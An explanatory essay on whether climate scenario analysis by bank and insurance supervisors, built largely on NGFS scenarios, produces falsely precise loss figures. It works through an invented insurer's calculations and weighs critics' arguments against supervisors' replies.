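# The false-precision objection to climate scenario analysis in financial supervision

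## How a climate scenario becomes a loss figure

In climate scenario analysis, financial supervisors have banks and insurers estimate how a specified climate future would affect their finances. A supervisor might ask an insurer what would happen to its flood claims in a much warmer world, or to its investments if governments suddenly made carbon emissions expensive. The results are usually sums of money. The false-precision objection is that nobody knows enough about the climate and economy of 2050 to justify such exact sums.

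### Supervisors, scenarios and the ORSA

A prudential supervisor works to keep banks able to repay depositors and insurers able to pay claims. In Britain, this supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. A supervisor's main tool is capital, the surplus of a firm's assets over its liabilities, which absorbs losses before customers bear them. *PS25/25* (2025), the policy statement behind the PRA's current climate expectations, explains that the standard capital requirement for an insurer covers a loss of a size expected once in 200 years, over a horizon of only one year.

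One year is short for a risk that builds over decades. The PRA concedes this and looks to the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) to make up for it. In an ORSA, an insurer regularly assesses its risks and capital needs and reports the results to its supervisor. The amended EU rules (published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database) require insurers to carry out an ORSA every year, and again without delay if their risks change significantly, though small and simple firms may do it every two years. The rules also list climate change, alongside pandemics, among the developments an insurer has to consider. EU rule-makers explain in a recital (reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law) that insurers struggle to estimate climate risks from past data alone because these risks are long-term, non-linear and systemic.

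Scenario analysis works out the consequences of a specified possible future without claiming that it will happen. This distinguishes it from a forecast, such as 1.2% economic growth next year, which can be checked against the outcome. A stress test is narrower than scenario analysis. *Climate Stress Testing* (Acharya, Berner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a quantitative check on whether a bank's capital would fall below the legal minimum under severe but plausible conditions. The paper also quotes Lael Brainard, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who reserved "stress test" for short-run exercises about capital and "scenario analysis" for exploratory work over long horizons. In practice people use the terms loosely, and the paper itself uses "climate stress test" for both.

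### The NGFS and the duty to use scenarios

Most of the scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and supervisors launched in Paris in December 2017. According to NGFS (2025), it had 147 members and 23 observers by December 2025. It publishes its long-term scenarios free of charge in numbered phases. Phase V, the latest when NGFS (2025) was published, appeared in November 2024 with seven scenarios. The NGFS promised a successor for the end of 2026, but its list of publications did not yet show one in late October.

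NGFS (2024) sorts the seven scenarios by how much physical risk and transition risk they contain. Physical risk is financial loss from the changing climate, either acute (a storm, a flood) or chronic (gradual warming). Transition risk is financial loss from the move to a low-carbon economy. In the "orderly" scenarios, such as Net Zero 2050, governments act early and tighten policy gradually, and both risks stay fairly low. In Delayed Transition, annual emissions do not fall until 2030, and governments then need strong policies to keep warming below 2 °C, which makes the transition more disruptive. In Current Policies, governments keep only the policies they have already implemented, warming reaches about 3 °C, and the losses are physical. The remaining scenarios fall between these, including Fragmented World, in which some countries act late and others do very little.

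Some supervisors use this material to run an exercise for many firms at once. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by Forvis Mazars, lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada as users of Phase II, Singapore's supervisor as a user of Phase III, and the authorities in Hong Kong and Japan as users of Phase IV. Other supervisors, now including the PRA, tell firms to do the analysis and let them choose the scenario.

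At the end of 2026, legal requirements differ by jurisdiction. The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) explains that a new Article 45a of Solvency II, the directive that governs insurance supervision, will require EU insurers to analyse material climate risk in their own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). The amending law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), applies only from 30 January 2027. The European Commission has also postponed the detailed technical standard on managing sustainability risk until October 2027, and small and non-complex insurers need not analyse long-term climate scenarios, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

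Britain is further along. The PRA's *SS5/25* (2025), which sets out the supervisor's expectations on climate risk, took effect on 3 December 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *Forward-looking, strategic and ambitious* (2026), it applies to all UK insurers and banks but not to the UK branches of foreign ones. Firms had until 3 June 2026 to compare their practice with it. The United States has gone the other way. The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, and the federal banking agencies withdrew their climate-risk principles later that year.

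### From emissions to national output

Take an imaginary insurer, Harbour Mutual, which covers homes across the north of England. It has £180 million of capital against a requirement of £120 million, and it holds £400 million of bonds, £80 million of them from electricity, steel and cement companies. For its next ORSA it picks two NGFS scenarios, Current Policies and Delayed Transition. (All of Harbour's figures here are invented for the arithmetic.)

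The calculation begins with a path of greenhouse-gas emissions through the century. Harbour has no part in making this path, which comes from integrated assessment models that represent the economy, energy use, emissions and climate together. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the NGFS's three models work. All start from the same middle-of-the-road projection, in which, by 2050, the world has 9.5 billion people and its output has grown to $281 trillion, from $112 trillion in 2015. The modellers impose a climate policy, using laws and pledges as they stood in March 2024, and each model calculates a mix of fuels, power stations and land use that satisfies it.

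The three models calculate their paths differently. REMIND-MAgPIE solves for the path with the highest welfare and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM for the one with the lowest cost. Both assume perfect foresight, so investment in 2030 already reflects prices in 2080. In the third model, GCAM, decisions take account of only the near future. To make the policy shift in Delayed Transition a surprise, the modellers have to solve the years before and after 2030 separately.

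The same calculation also produces a carbon price. This is a shadow price, meaning the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to reach the target the modellers imposed. It is neither a market price nor a forecast of what a government will charge. Ju and colleagues ask readers to take it as a signal of how strict policy is. But a later step multiplies it by national emissions to get carbon revenue, which the economic model treats as money a government has collected. In the orderly scenarios, half of this revenue goes to public investment and half to paying down debt, while in the others it all goes to tax cuts.

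Supervisors and firms want figures for individual countries, but the models divide the world into between 12 and 32 regions. An algorithm called DSCALE produces national figures by starting each country from its own recent data and moving it gradually towards the regional average. The NGFS's researchers choose the year in which a country reaches that average. For final energy demand, they chose 2100 in Net Zero 2050 and 2200 in Delayed Transition. A national figure for 2040 therefore depends on their judgement of what fits each scenario's story.

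Next, a climate model called MAGICC turns emissions into a global average temperature. The NGFS then estimates economic loss from that temperature in two separate ways.

The broader route uses a damage function, the equation that turns a change in climate into a loss of economic output. In its simplest form:

$$Y = Y_0 \times (1 - D(T))$$

Here $Y_0$ is output in a world without climate change, $T$ is warming, and $D(T)$ is the share of output lost at that level of warming. Economists estimate $D$ from how output changed in the past when temperature and rainfall varied, then apply that relationship to the temperatures in the scenario. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out sea-level rise, extremes that have not yet occurred, and future adaptation.

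They also say it is unresolved how long the damage lasts, and this choice has a very large effect. Suppose a year of extra heat cuts output by 1%. If the economy recovers fully the next year, output is 1% lower after 25 such years. If it never recovers any of the loss, output is about 22% lower, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times is about 0.78. The historical data do not settle well where the truth lies between these extremes. The Phase V function falls between them, with effects that fade slowly.

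Phase I of the NGFS scenarios used three damage functions and so gave a range of results. From Phase II on, the NGFS used only one, reasoning that the climate models and integrated assessment models already introduced plenty of uncertainty. Under the Current Policies scenario, the Phase V function puts the loss in 2050 at 14.8% of world output, a figure based on a study since retracted from *Nature*. The loss is measured against a hypothetical world without climate change, not against today's output. Subtracting it from the $281 trillion projected for 2050 leaves about $239 trillion, still more than twice the output of 2015.

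In the other route to a loss figure, researchers assess drought, extreme heat, river floods and tropical cyclones separately. They estimate the direct harm from each, such as lost crops or damaged buildings, and treat it as a shock to the economy. The NGFS warns against adding the results of the two routes together, because some damage may be counted twice.

Either way, the figures then go into NiGEM, a model of the world economy from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, which calculates national output, inflation and interest rates. The modellers make choices at this stage too. For Delayed Transition, they add one percentage point to the return that investors demand on business investment in 2031 and 2032, to represent a loss of confidence. Interest rates follow a fixed rule that responds to inflation and nominal national income. When the modellers feed in the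 losses from the damage function, however, they use the median temperature path and switch off the responses of trade and monetary policy to isolate the effects within each country. In that run, a recession abroad therefore does not hurt British exporters, although it would in reality.

### From national output to one insurer

Harbour now has a set of national figures, but it can't tell from them which of the houses it insures will flood. The NGFS offers a public tool, the Climate Impact Explorer, with maps of physical hazards. But its flood damage estimates cover only rivers and hold buildings and their values at 2005 levels. The tool also leaves out coastal flooding and winter storms, which are a large part of a British home insurer's business. Ju and colleagues recommend using the tool to supplement national and regional assessments, not to replace them.

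So Harbour licenses a catastrophe model from a vendor, as the PRA allows. This software simulates many thousands of possible years of weather over a map of the insured buildings and adds up the claims. The vendor also supplies an adjustment for the warming that Current Policies implies by 2050. Suppose today's once-in-200-years loss from flood and storm is £150 million, and the adjustment raises it by 30%, to £195 million.

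How much of the loss Harbour bears depends on its reinsurance (insurance for insurers), which pays for losses between £60 million and £150 million in a year. Today the bad year would cost Harbour £60 million and leave it with £120 million of capital, exactly its requirement. In the scenario, Harbour also bears the £45 million above the reinsurer's limit, so its own loss rises to £105 million and its capital falls to £75 million, which breaches the requirement.

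In this last step, Harbour makes perhaps the least realistic assumption in the whole chain. It places its 2026 business in the climate of 2050, with the same houses, flood walls, premiums and reinsurance. A real insurer would have rewritten nearly every contract about twenty times by then. Holding the business fixed keeps the calculation manageable and shows where the firm is exposed, but the result does not predict Harbour's accounts.

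Delayed Transition affects Harbour through its investments. The NGFS provides the carbon price and the interest rates, but Harbour's analysts or another vendor must judge whether a particular steelmaker can pass the carbon price on to customers. Suppose they conclude that investors will want an extra percentage point of yield on Harbour's £80 million of high-carbon bonds, and the scenario has interest rates rising by half a point. If bond prices fall about 5% for each point of yield, Harbour loses £4 million on the high-carbon bonds from the extra yield and another £10 million across the whole portfolio from the rise in interest rates. Most of the £14 million therefore comes from the interest-rate rule in a macroeconomic model, which is probably not what Harbour's directors mean by climate risk.

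A bank models borrowers instead of houses. It estimates how lower output or a higher carbon price would affect a company's profits, and from that the chance that the company stops repaying its loan. Acharya and colleagues point out that bank loans typically run for three to five years, so damage that arrives in the 2040s will rarely cause a default on a loan now outstanding. Market prices can move much sooner, because investors may mark down a bond or share today if they expect damage later.

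### What makes a figure falsely precise

Harbour's risk team writes "£45.0 million" in the ORSA. Suppose the vendor admits that the 30% adjustment could as easily be 15% or 45%. The extra loss could then be anywhere from £22.5 million to £67.5 million, so giving it to one decimal place is false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Reinsurance makes the uncertainty worse for Harbour. The total loss from flood and storm varies by only about a quarter across that range, but the amount Harbour bears beyond today's £60 million varies threefold.

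A range can also be falsely precise if it is too narrow. Running a scenario through all three integrated assessment models gives a range of results, but they all rely on the same damage function, so the range does not show how much a different one would change the results.

Critics often confuse false precision with other problems that need different evidence and different remedies. One is bias, which pushes estimates consistently too high or too low. If Harbour had relied on a tool that left out winter storms, its loss figure would be too low whether it reported "£41.3 million" or "roughly £40 million". Wide uncertainty is a limit of the evidence, not a reporting fault. A team that writes "somewhere between £20 million and £70 million, and we cannot narrow it" is being vague but honest. A figure can also be irrelevant. An exact and correct figure for 2050 might still make no difference to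 a firm that can reprice its policies every year. Rounding fixes false precision, but it doesn't fix a biased model or make an irrelevant question useful. Showing that a loss estimate was wrong also doesn't, by itself, show that it was stated too precisely.

Critics make three objections to mandatory climate scenarios, and only the first is about precision. It is that firms and supervisors report figures more exact than the long chain of assumptions behind them can support. The second is that the exercise is a ritual, in which firms produce the documents their supervisor wants and go on lending and underwriting as before. The third is that it exceeds the mandate of a prudential supervisor, whose legal duty is to keep firms solvent, not to steer the economy through climate change.

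## The case that the numbers are spuriously exact

Economists were objecting to false precision in climate modelling before the NGFS existed. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that governments can learn "very little" from integrated assessment models. He was writing about the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government had just raised its estimate from $21 to $33, and Pindyck thought the three models used to produce it were "close to useless" for setting policy.

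The core of this critique applies to banks and insurers, though some of it doesn't, and the NGFS uses different models. Economists have to extend the damage function past anything they have observed, and its errors then combine with errors elsewhere in the calculation. The total also leaves out whatever the models can't represent. The result still looks like an exact sum of money, and even people who know about these problems come to rely on it.

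### A curve drawn past the data

In DICE, the best known of the three models, the damage function is:

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi_1 T + \pi_2 T^2}$$

Here $L(T)$ is the share of output that remains after warming of $T$, so a value of 0.97 means a loss of 3%. No economic theory determines this shape. Pindyck complains that modellers choose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ to give losses that sound about right, typically 1% or 2% of output at 2 °C and 2% to 4% at 3 or 4 °C. Some modellers cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for such percentages, but the IPCC took its figures from a survey of the same kind of model.

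If the loss at 3 °C really is 3%, the formula without its linear term, and with $\pi_2$ chosen to match, gives a loss of 1.4% at 2 °C and 11% at 6 °C. A modeller who expected damage to accelerate might replace the square with a cube, which Pindyck considers just as arbitrary. With the same loss at 3 °C, the cubic gives 0.9% at 2 °C and 20% at 6 °C. At 2 °C the two curves differ by about half a percentage point of output, which would be very hard to detect in economic data. At 6 °C they differ by about nine points.

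In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) writes that the DICE function "is made up out of thin air". The NGFS can fairly reply that its own function came from historical data, though by way of the retracted study. But Pindyck also points out that studies of past weather cover short periods and small fluctuations, and this objection does apply to the NGFS function. The studies include no country that warmed by 5 °C and then lived with the change for 20 or 50 years. An economist can learn from one hot summer how heat affects a harvest, but farmers who expected every summer to be hot might change crops or give up farming, and the data contain little of either.

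Modellers often respond to doubts like these with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain number a probability distribution, run the model thousands of times with random draws, and report the spread of results. Pindyck argues that this achieves nothing, because the distributions are as arbitrary as the equation. In earlier work he took three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different values for avoiding the warming. The simulation also varies coefficients such as $\pi_2$ but not the form of the equation, so it can't show what would happen if the squared term were cubed. Saying that simulation achieves nothing seems too strong, since it shows how wide the range of results is if the equation is right. But that range is a minimum for the uncertainty, and firms tend to present it as the whole.

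The critique's famous objection about discount rates matters less to a supervisor. The social cost of carbon adds up harm over many decades, so it depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. William Nordhaus's estimate of $11 a tonne and Nicholas Stern's of more than $200 differ mainly because they use different rates. A scenario that reports lost output in 2050 doesn't add up harm over time in this way, but the modeller still has other choices to make. The NGFS, for example, chooses the year in which a country's energy demand reaches the regional average.

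### How errors combine

At some steps the calculation magnifies an error. Pindyck's example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simple climate model gives it as:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0}{1 - f}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the warming without feedbacks and $f$ is the strength of the feedbacks. If $\lambda_0$ is 1.2 °C, raising $f$ from 0.6 to 0.7 raises sensitivity from 3 °C to 4 °C. Raising $f$ again to 0.8 raises sensitivity to 6 °C.

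Spurious exactness is a bigger problem in estimates for 2100 than for 2050. In *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty*, Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven (2021) regard the global climate of the next two or three decades as fairly well known, tipping points aside. Warming under high and low emission paths differs by only about 0.7 °C in 2050, compared with about 3 °C in 2100. Chenet and colleagues see more difficulty in the later steps, where modellers must estimate how warming affects a particular building and how governments, firms and investors react.

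Most of those later steps are multiplications. Consider an invented insurer that covers €20 billion of homes in river valleys. It expects 2 °C of further local warming and, for each degree, an extra 1% of the homes flooding in a bad year. A flooded home loses a quarter of its value, and reinsurance leaves the insurer with 40% of the bill. In millions of euros, the extra loss is:

$$20{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.25 \times 0.40 = 40$$

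The insurer knows its €20 billion of exposure exactly. For each of the other four numbers, it is 90% sure that the true value lies between half and double its estimate. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, so that the true value is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it.

If the four errors, each a factor of two, are independent, they partly cancel. The combined error grows with the square root of the number of errors, so it comes to two doublings, or a factor of four either way. If the errors are fully correlated, they don't cancel, and the combined error is four doublings, or a factor of 16.

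| How the four errors relate | 90% range for the loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | €10 million to €160 million | €57 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | €4.5 million to €360 million | €97 million |
| Fully correlated | €2.5 million to €640 million | €166 million |

The median estimate is €40 million in every row, meaning the true loss is as likely to be above it as below. The average is higher because the range extends much further above the median than below it. An insurer that set aside €40 million as its "expected loss" would therefore set aside too little, even in the mildest case.

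Assuming that the errors are independent probably understates the total error. If the valleys warm more than the insurer expects, floods will probably be deeper as well as more frequent, and reinsurers may withdraw cover as claims rise. Errors can also offset one another, as when a government builds flood walls after the first bad year, but a risk team can't count on that.

Now suppose the insurer uses slightly different inputs and its software prints €41.7 million. Raising each of the four factors by 1% turns 40.0 into 41.6, so the difference between 40 and 41.7 is meaningful only if the insurer knows the factors to within about 1%, but it knows them only to within a factor of two. Even if the errors are independent, the chance that the true loss rounds to €41.7 million is about one in 900, and the chance that it lies between €35 million and €45 million is about one in eight. A director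 who reads "41.7" will naturally assume that the true loss is somewhere in the forties, when it most likely isn't.

### What never enters the model

The ranges in the table hold only if the loss is the product of those four factors and the errors have the assumed shape. They do not account for a possible dam failure.

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, physicists who work on forecasting, discuss this problem in *Escape from model-land* (2019). They use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which the modeller has written all the rules, so every probability is well defined. Anyone who applies such a probability unchanged to the real world is in effect judging that the model's structure is perfect. Thompson and Smith call an important event that the model could not have produced a "Big Surprise". Their financial example is the crisis of 2007–08. Many central banks used economic models that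 had no financial sector, so a banking collapse may have been impossible in them.

Weather forecasters can find such gaps because they issue a forecast every few hours for years and see how each one turns out. Thompson and Smith call this a weather-like task. Estimating a bank's losses in 2050 is, in their terms, a climate-like task. There may be only one forecast, and the modellers will have replaced the model long before anyone can check that forecast.

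They also argue that in a chaotic system, a small error in the equations can eventually make the forecast probabilities wildly wrong, which they call the Hawkmoth Effect. It isn't obvious that this applies to a damage function, which is a smooth curve rather than a chaotic system. The NGFS's figures are more vulnerable to the simpler objection that nobody has been able to test the curve at 3 °C.

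The IPCC handled this problem well in its projections of global temperature in 2100. It took the range that climate models gave with 90% probability and judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling inside it. If the insurer's experts made the same judgement about the range of €10 million to €160 million, and kept the lognormal shape, their 90% range would run from about €4 million to €420 million. This judgement would widen the range far more than years of work on the inputs might narrow it.

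Chenet and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply meaningful probabilities. They build on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds can be known, and uncertainty, where they can't. A local bakery can use past sales to predict fairly well how many loaves it will sell tomorrow, but nobody can predict how many loaves Europeans will buy in January 2049. Chenet and colleagues argue that climate change puts finance under deep uncertainty (they call it "radical"), in which experts neither know nor agree on the right model or the probabilities.

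Scenarios avoid part of this problem because they don't need probabilities, but someone still has to choose which ones to run. Chenet and colleagues count 222 emission paths that the IPCC considered compatible with 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming and another 189 that lead to warmer worlds. To connect even one of these paths to the financial system, modellers have to trace the shock through supply chains, company accounts and markets in which investors react to one another. Chenet and colleagues also criticise a 2019 Bank of England plan that, by their account, never uses the word "uncertainty". The plan would have held banks' 2020 balance sheets fixed until 2050 and tested them against physical damage from a still later period.

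Campaigners have taken up the same points. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asked for comments on climate scenario analysis. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, responded jointly with the Sierra Club and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. Their *2024 Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Climate Scenario Analysis Comment* (2024) objects that scenarios often leave out tipping points, mass migration and shocks to food supplies. The groups want supervisors to describe such things in words where modellers can't quantify them.

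Omissions affect transition risk as well. Nina Chen was chief climate risk officer at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, until March 2025. She points out in *The blind men and the climate scenario elephant* that the NGFS's most ambitious short-term scenario has battery costs falling by 40% between 2024 and 2030. Actual costs fell by 30% in the two years to 2024 and by another 15% by early 2025. Models that settle into a smooth equilibrium have difficulty with technologies that spread suddenly.

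Public Citizen and Chen, like many actuaries, believe that the missing items bias the loss estimates downward, which is a different objection from false precision.

### How a figure takes over

So far the argument shows that the figures are very uncertain, which most supervisors would accept. The objection holds only if people also treat the figures as more certain than they are.

Pindyck thinks complicated models carry "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares them with the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which predicted that the world would run short of natural resources. He thinks the economics in those models was poor because it left out how rising prices lead people to use less of a material and look for substitutes. People trusted the models partly because they ran on a computer. He adds that today's climate modellers take much more care over the science.

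Public Citizen has the same fear about supervisors. It warns that they "may mistake granularity for accuracy" when an exercise produces detailed losses for each bank, and proposes attaching large margins of error and a clear statement of what is missing. But the comment also asks for finer data by place, period and industry, which would help a bank decide which borrowers to worry about but would also produce more of the detailed figures that the groups distrust.

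Chen is less hopeful about disclaimers. Institutions often tell her that their analysis showed only mild losses, so they face little climate risk and need do nothing. Some of them understand the model's limits well, but in her view they give "a tidy number" more weight than what they know. She proposes labeling such results "Partial estimate. Likely underestimates. Use for education, not risk quantification."

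This is the least well supported part of the argument. Chen has seen the industry from the inside, but she reports conversations and does not count how many firms reasoned this way. Pindyck offers a historical analogy. Neither shows that a board given "€41.7 million" decides differently from one given "somewhere between €10 million and €160 million". Some probably would, especially if the firm's capital could absorb €41.7 million easily but €160 million only with difficulty.

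### What survives a bad estimate

The critics mostly don't conclude that a figure is useless because it is wildly uncertain. Thompson and Smith say they don't want to discard models. They helped a network of humanitarian charities act on forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan, where a forecast several days ahead was reliable enough to use. They also think it is useful to tell a client that a model can't help with a particular question.

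Pindyck's own alternative also relies on numbers. He would ask experts for a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities. In his illustration, output 50 years from now has a 20% chance of being 10% lower, a 10% chance of being 30% lower and a 5% chance of being 50% lower. The expected loss is 7.5%. These inputs are no better founded than a damage function, but there are only six, and anyone can see and dispute them. Pindyck also rejects the idea that ignorance is a reason to wait, and compares cutting emissions to buying insurance.

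The ranking of exposures is probably the most useful information a bank or insurer can get from a bad estimate. Suppose the insurer with €40 million at risk in the river valleys has a second group of homes on higher ground, with an estimated loss of €15 million. Both estimates multiply the same kinds of inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two and independent of the others. If the two groups share every error, both estimates are wrong by the same multiple, so the valley homes are still the riskier group even if both losses are really ten times as large.

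Usually the groups share only some errors. If three of the four factors are common to both and each group has its own error in the fourth, the ranking of which group is riskier has about a 95% chance of being right. If all the errors are separate, the chance falls to about 79%. Uncertainty in a global damage function therefore has little effect on the ranking, because both groups share the error, but uncertainty in local flood maps can make it unreliable.

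Omissions can also make a risk ranking wrong. The NGFS's public tool leaves out coastal flooding, so an insurer that relied on it might rank a seaside town as safer than an inland one. In other cases the ranking depends on the scenario, and even full agreement about the climate would not settle it. Chenet and colleagues concede that they know of no strong evidence that loans to carbon-intensive firms are riskier today than loans to green ones. A coal company becomes the worse borrower if governments force a rapid transition. If they don't, an established coal company may well outlast a young firm that makes equipment for a green economy that doesn't develop.

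A firm needs only a ranking of its risks to decide which borrowers to question first or where to send a surveyor. But even a perfect ranking isn't enough to decide whether a risk is material or how much capital to hold against it. Those decisions depend on the size of the risk, which the errors distort most.

### Capital without a precise estimate

Chenet and colleagues think supervisors should act on what they already know rather than wait for good estimates, because those may never come and delay makes the danger worse. They draw on the precautionary principle, which the 1992 UN climate convention applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. They also quote Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, who argued for simple capital rules on the ground that it is "better to be roughly right than precisely wrong".

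Chenet and colleagues model their proposal on mortgage lending. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and supervisors gained powers to limit how much people could borrow against the value of a home or against their income. They used their judgement and a few indicators, such as the ratio of mortgage credit to national output, without first calculating the ideal amount of mortgage debt. Under the similar proposal for carbon, banks would hold more capital against loans to carbon-intensive firms and face limits on the share of such loans, and supervisors could prohibit lending for the dirtiest activities, such as thermal coal, within a year or two. Chenet and colleagues also suggest reversing the burden of proof, so that a bank would have to show that a suspect loan does no harm. Public Citizen makes similar requests.

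Part of this programme has since reached official guidance. The NGFS published an updated guide for supervisors on 21 September 2026. According to De Meulemeester (2026), in *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*, the guide proposes an extra capital buffer for banks whose lending to high-emitting sectors passes a set threshold, and higher capital requirements for banks with many mortgages in flood-prone areas. No authority has yet introduced a blanket climate buffer, and the guide is not binding because, as NGFS chair Mauderer (2026) explained, the NGFS neither supervises firms nor sets standards. ESG Post's *ECB updates good practices toolkit* describes banks that have, on their own initiative, defined specific buffers for nature-related losses in their internal capital assessments. The European Central Bank prefers that banks work with risky clients rather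 than exclude whole industries.

But a supervisor who turns to a buffer to avoid relying on a doubtful estimate still needs one to set the buffer's size and the threshold that triggers it. Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to high-emitting firms and its supervisor thinks a sudden change of policy would cost it 4% of that, give or take a factor of four. The loss could be anything from €100 million to €1.6 billion. A buffer at the low end might leave the bank insolvent in the event it was meant for, while one at the high end could make loans too expensive for a steelmaker that needs to borrow to replace its blast furnaces.

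Supporters of precaution can reasonably answer that a supervisor can set the buffer at 5% of the loans because 5% is a round number, say so, and change it as banks respond. Nobody would mistake it for a measurement, so it would not be falsely precise. Chenet and colleagues expect supervisors to learn more by intervening and watching the results than by refining forecasts. Still, this approach gives no reason to choose 5% over 2%. Supervisors had many past housing crashes to guide them on mortgages, but they have never seen a rapid worldwide move away from fossil fuels.

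Precaution doesn't always determine which way a supervisor should act either. Chenet and colleagues admit that a quick prohibition on coal lending would increase transition risk in the short run, but ask supervisors to accept this because the prohibition might help prevent greater physical damage. A supervisor can't make that trade-off responsibly without some idea of the size of both risks. A targeted buffer also depends on ranking loans correctly, which is difficult when the ranking changes with the scenario. The economist John Cochrane favours more capital against losses of every kind, which would remove the need to rank loans, though someone would still have to decide how much capital to require.

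## The supervisors' reply that scenarios are not forecasts

Supervisors accept most of what Pindyck and the other critics say about uncertainty. They reply that a scenario shouldn't be judged as a forecast because it is conditional. It describes roughly how much an insurer would lose, and how, if emissions and policy followed a particular path. The insurer can learn from working through the scenario even if the world takes a different path.

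Täger and Dikau (2023) explain the theory behind this reply in *Purposeful scenario analysis*. Military and business planners use the same theory. Täger and Dikau argue that under deep uncertainty it may be a mistake to ask how likely a scenario is, because any answer would obscure how little anyone knows. They say planners should instead ask whether the scenario is plausible, and then work out how it would affect them.

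### Why supervisors want a figure at all

Even if nobody can trust the number, the best argument for requiring a calculation instead of a written description is that it makes a firm trace a loss through to its own accounts. The directors of Harbour Mutual, the invented insurer with £180 million of capital and reinsurance that stops at £150 million, presumably knew that floods would get worse. They may not have noticed that today's once-in-200-years loss already uses up the reinsurance, so every further pound of damage in such a year falls on Harbour itself. They would discover this from the calculation whether the vendor's adjustment for warming was 15%, 30% or 45%.

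The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets international standards for insurance supervision, gave a similar answer when it consulted on its climate guidance. Some respondents complained that the draft expected unrealistic accuracy. The IAIS replied in its *Summary of consultation comments on the draft Application Paper* (2025) that scenario analysis, like other models, may not give a precise assessment. It added that insurers can still use the analysis to see where they are exposed and to test whether their strategy and solvency would hold up, and that the qualitative results can matter as much as the numbers.

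Supervisors also doubt that a better method is available. The IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of climate-related risks in the insurance sector* (2025) shares the EU rule-makers' view that past data are a poor guide to climate risk. An insurer that projects the last 40 years of flood claims forward to 2050 is also guessing, because it assumes the climate will stay as it was.

The early exercises were also mainly for learning, and supervisors generally attached no capital charge to the results. By 2022 the NGFS and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had counted 67 climate scenario exercises completed, under way or planned in 36 jurisdictions. Täger and Dikau describe most of them as exploratory, with no direct and significant effect on supervisory requirements by May 2023. A falsely precise loss estimate does little harm if no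 firm has to hold capital against it. How much a firm learns, though, depends on who does the work. Supervisors' own staff gain most of the expertise when they run the models, and many banks that run the models themselves hand part of the job to consultants and may gain little expertise.

The remaining argument is that waiting for good data would mean starting too late. The PRA makes it in SS5/25, *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025). By the time physical damage is widespread, cutting emissions may no longer reverse much of it, and the longer the transition is delayed, the more disruptive it will probably be. This is a good reason for governments to act early, but a weaker reason for Harbour to model 2050 now, since Harbour can't do much about world emissions and can reprice its policies every year. The argument works better for a bank granting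 25-year mortgages on a flood plain, because it is committing its money today. It also applies to skills, which take years to build.

### Caveats, confidence levels and wording

The NGFS has added caveats as more firms use its scenarios. After users told it that the assumptions were hard to follow, it published explanatory notes in November 2025. In the cover note, NGFS (2025), it warns that damage could be worse than in the scenarios, for instance if the climate passes a tipping point (a threshold beyond which a change is very hard to reverse). The scenarios don't explicitly model the effects of tipping points, which are very uncertain and often take centuries to unfold. The NGFS also tells users that other researchers have criticised the damage study behind Phase V, disclaims liability for any use of the scenarios, and reminds banks that they remain responsible for managing their own risks.

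Other changes affect the data. The Climate Impact Explorer, the public tool for physical hazards, covers 45 indicators, such as heat, drought and heavy rain, and its 2025 update added a system for reporting how confident the researchers are in them. The NGFS has also added a "high climate response" version of Current Policies, which assumes the climate is more sensitive to emissions than in the best estimates. This partly answers Pindyck, who had identified climate sensitivity as a step where small errors grow.

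The NGFS does use some probabilities, and they are easy to misread. If the world cuts emissions as the Net Zero 2050 scenario describes, the NGFS gives at least a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, after a temporary overshoot. It does not assign a probability to the world making those cuts.

Its separate short-term scenarios run only to 2030, so anyone can compare them with events fairly soon, as Chen did with battery costs. They also don't rely on the disputed damage study.

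After consultation, the PRA changed its guidance on uncertainty in climate data. The draft had expected firms to "quantify" this uncertainty, but in PS25/25 the PRA agreed with respondents that this was too prescriptive. Under the final text, SS5/25, firms should assess the gaps in their data "to understand the extent of uncertainty" and take it into account when setting their risk appetite, the amount of risk the board is willing to run. The PRA also dropped an expectation that firms use conservative stand-ins for missing data, so they can now use any appropriate stand-in as long as they keep its weaknesses in mind.

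The first change removes a temptation to invent numbers. A firm that has to quantify its uncertainty about data it doesn't have may well do what Pindyck criticised and pick a probability distribution because it looks reasonable. But the concession is limited, because the PRA still wants boards to express risk appetite as limits on quantitative measures. Where uncertainty is material, it also wants sensitivity analysis, in which a firm changes an assumption and sees how far the result moves. A board setting a limit of £50 million can hardly allow for uncertainty without a rough idea of how large that uncertainty is.

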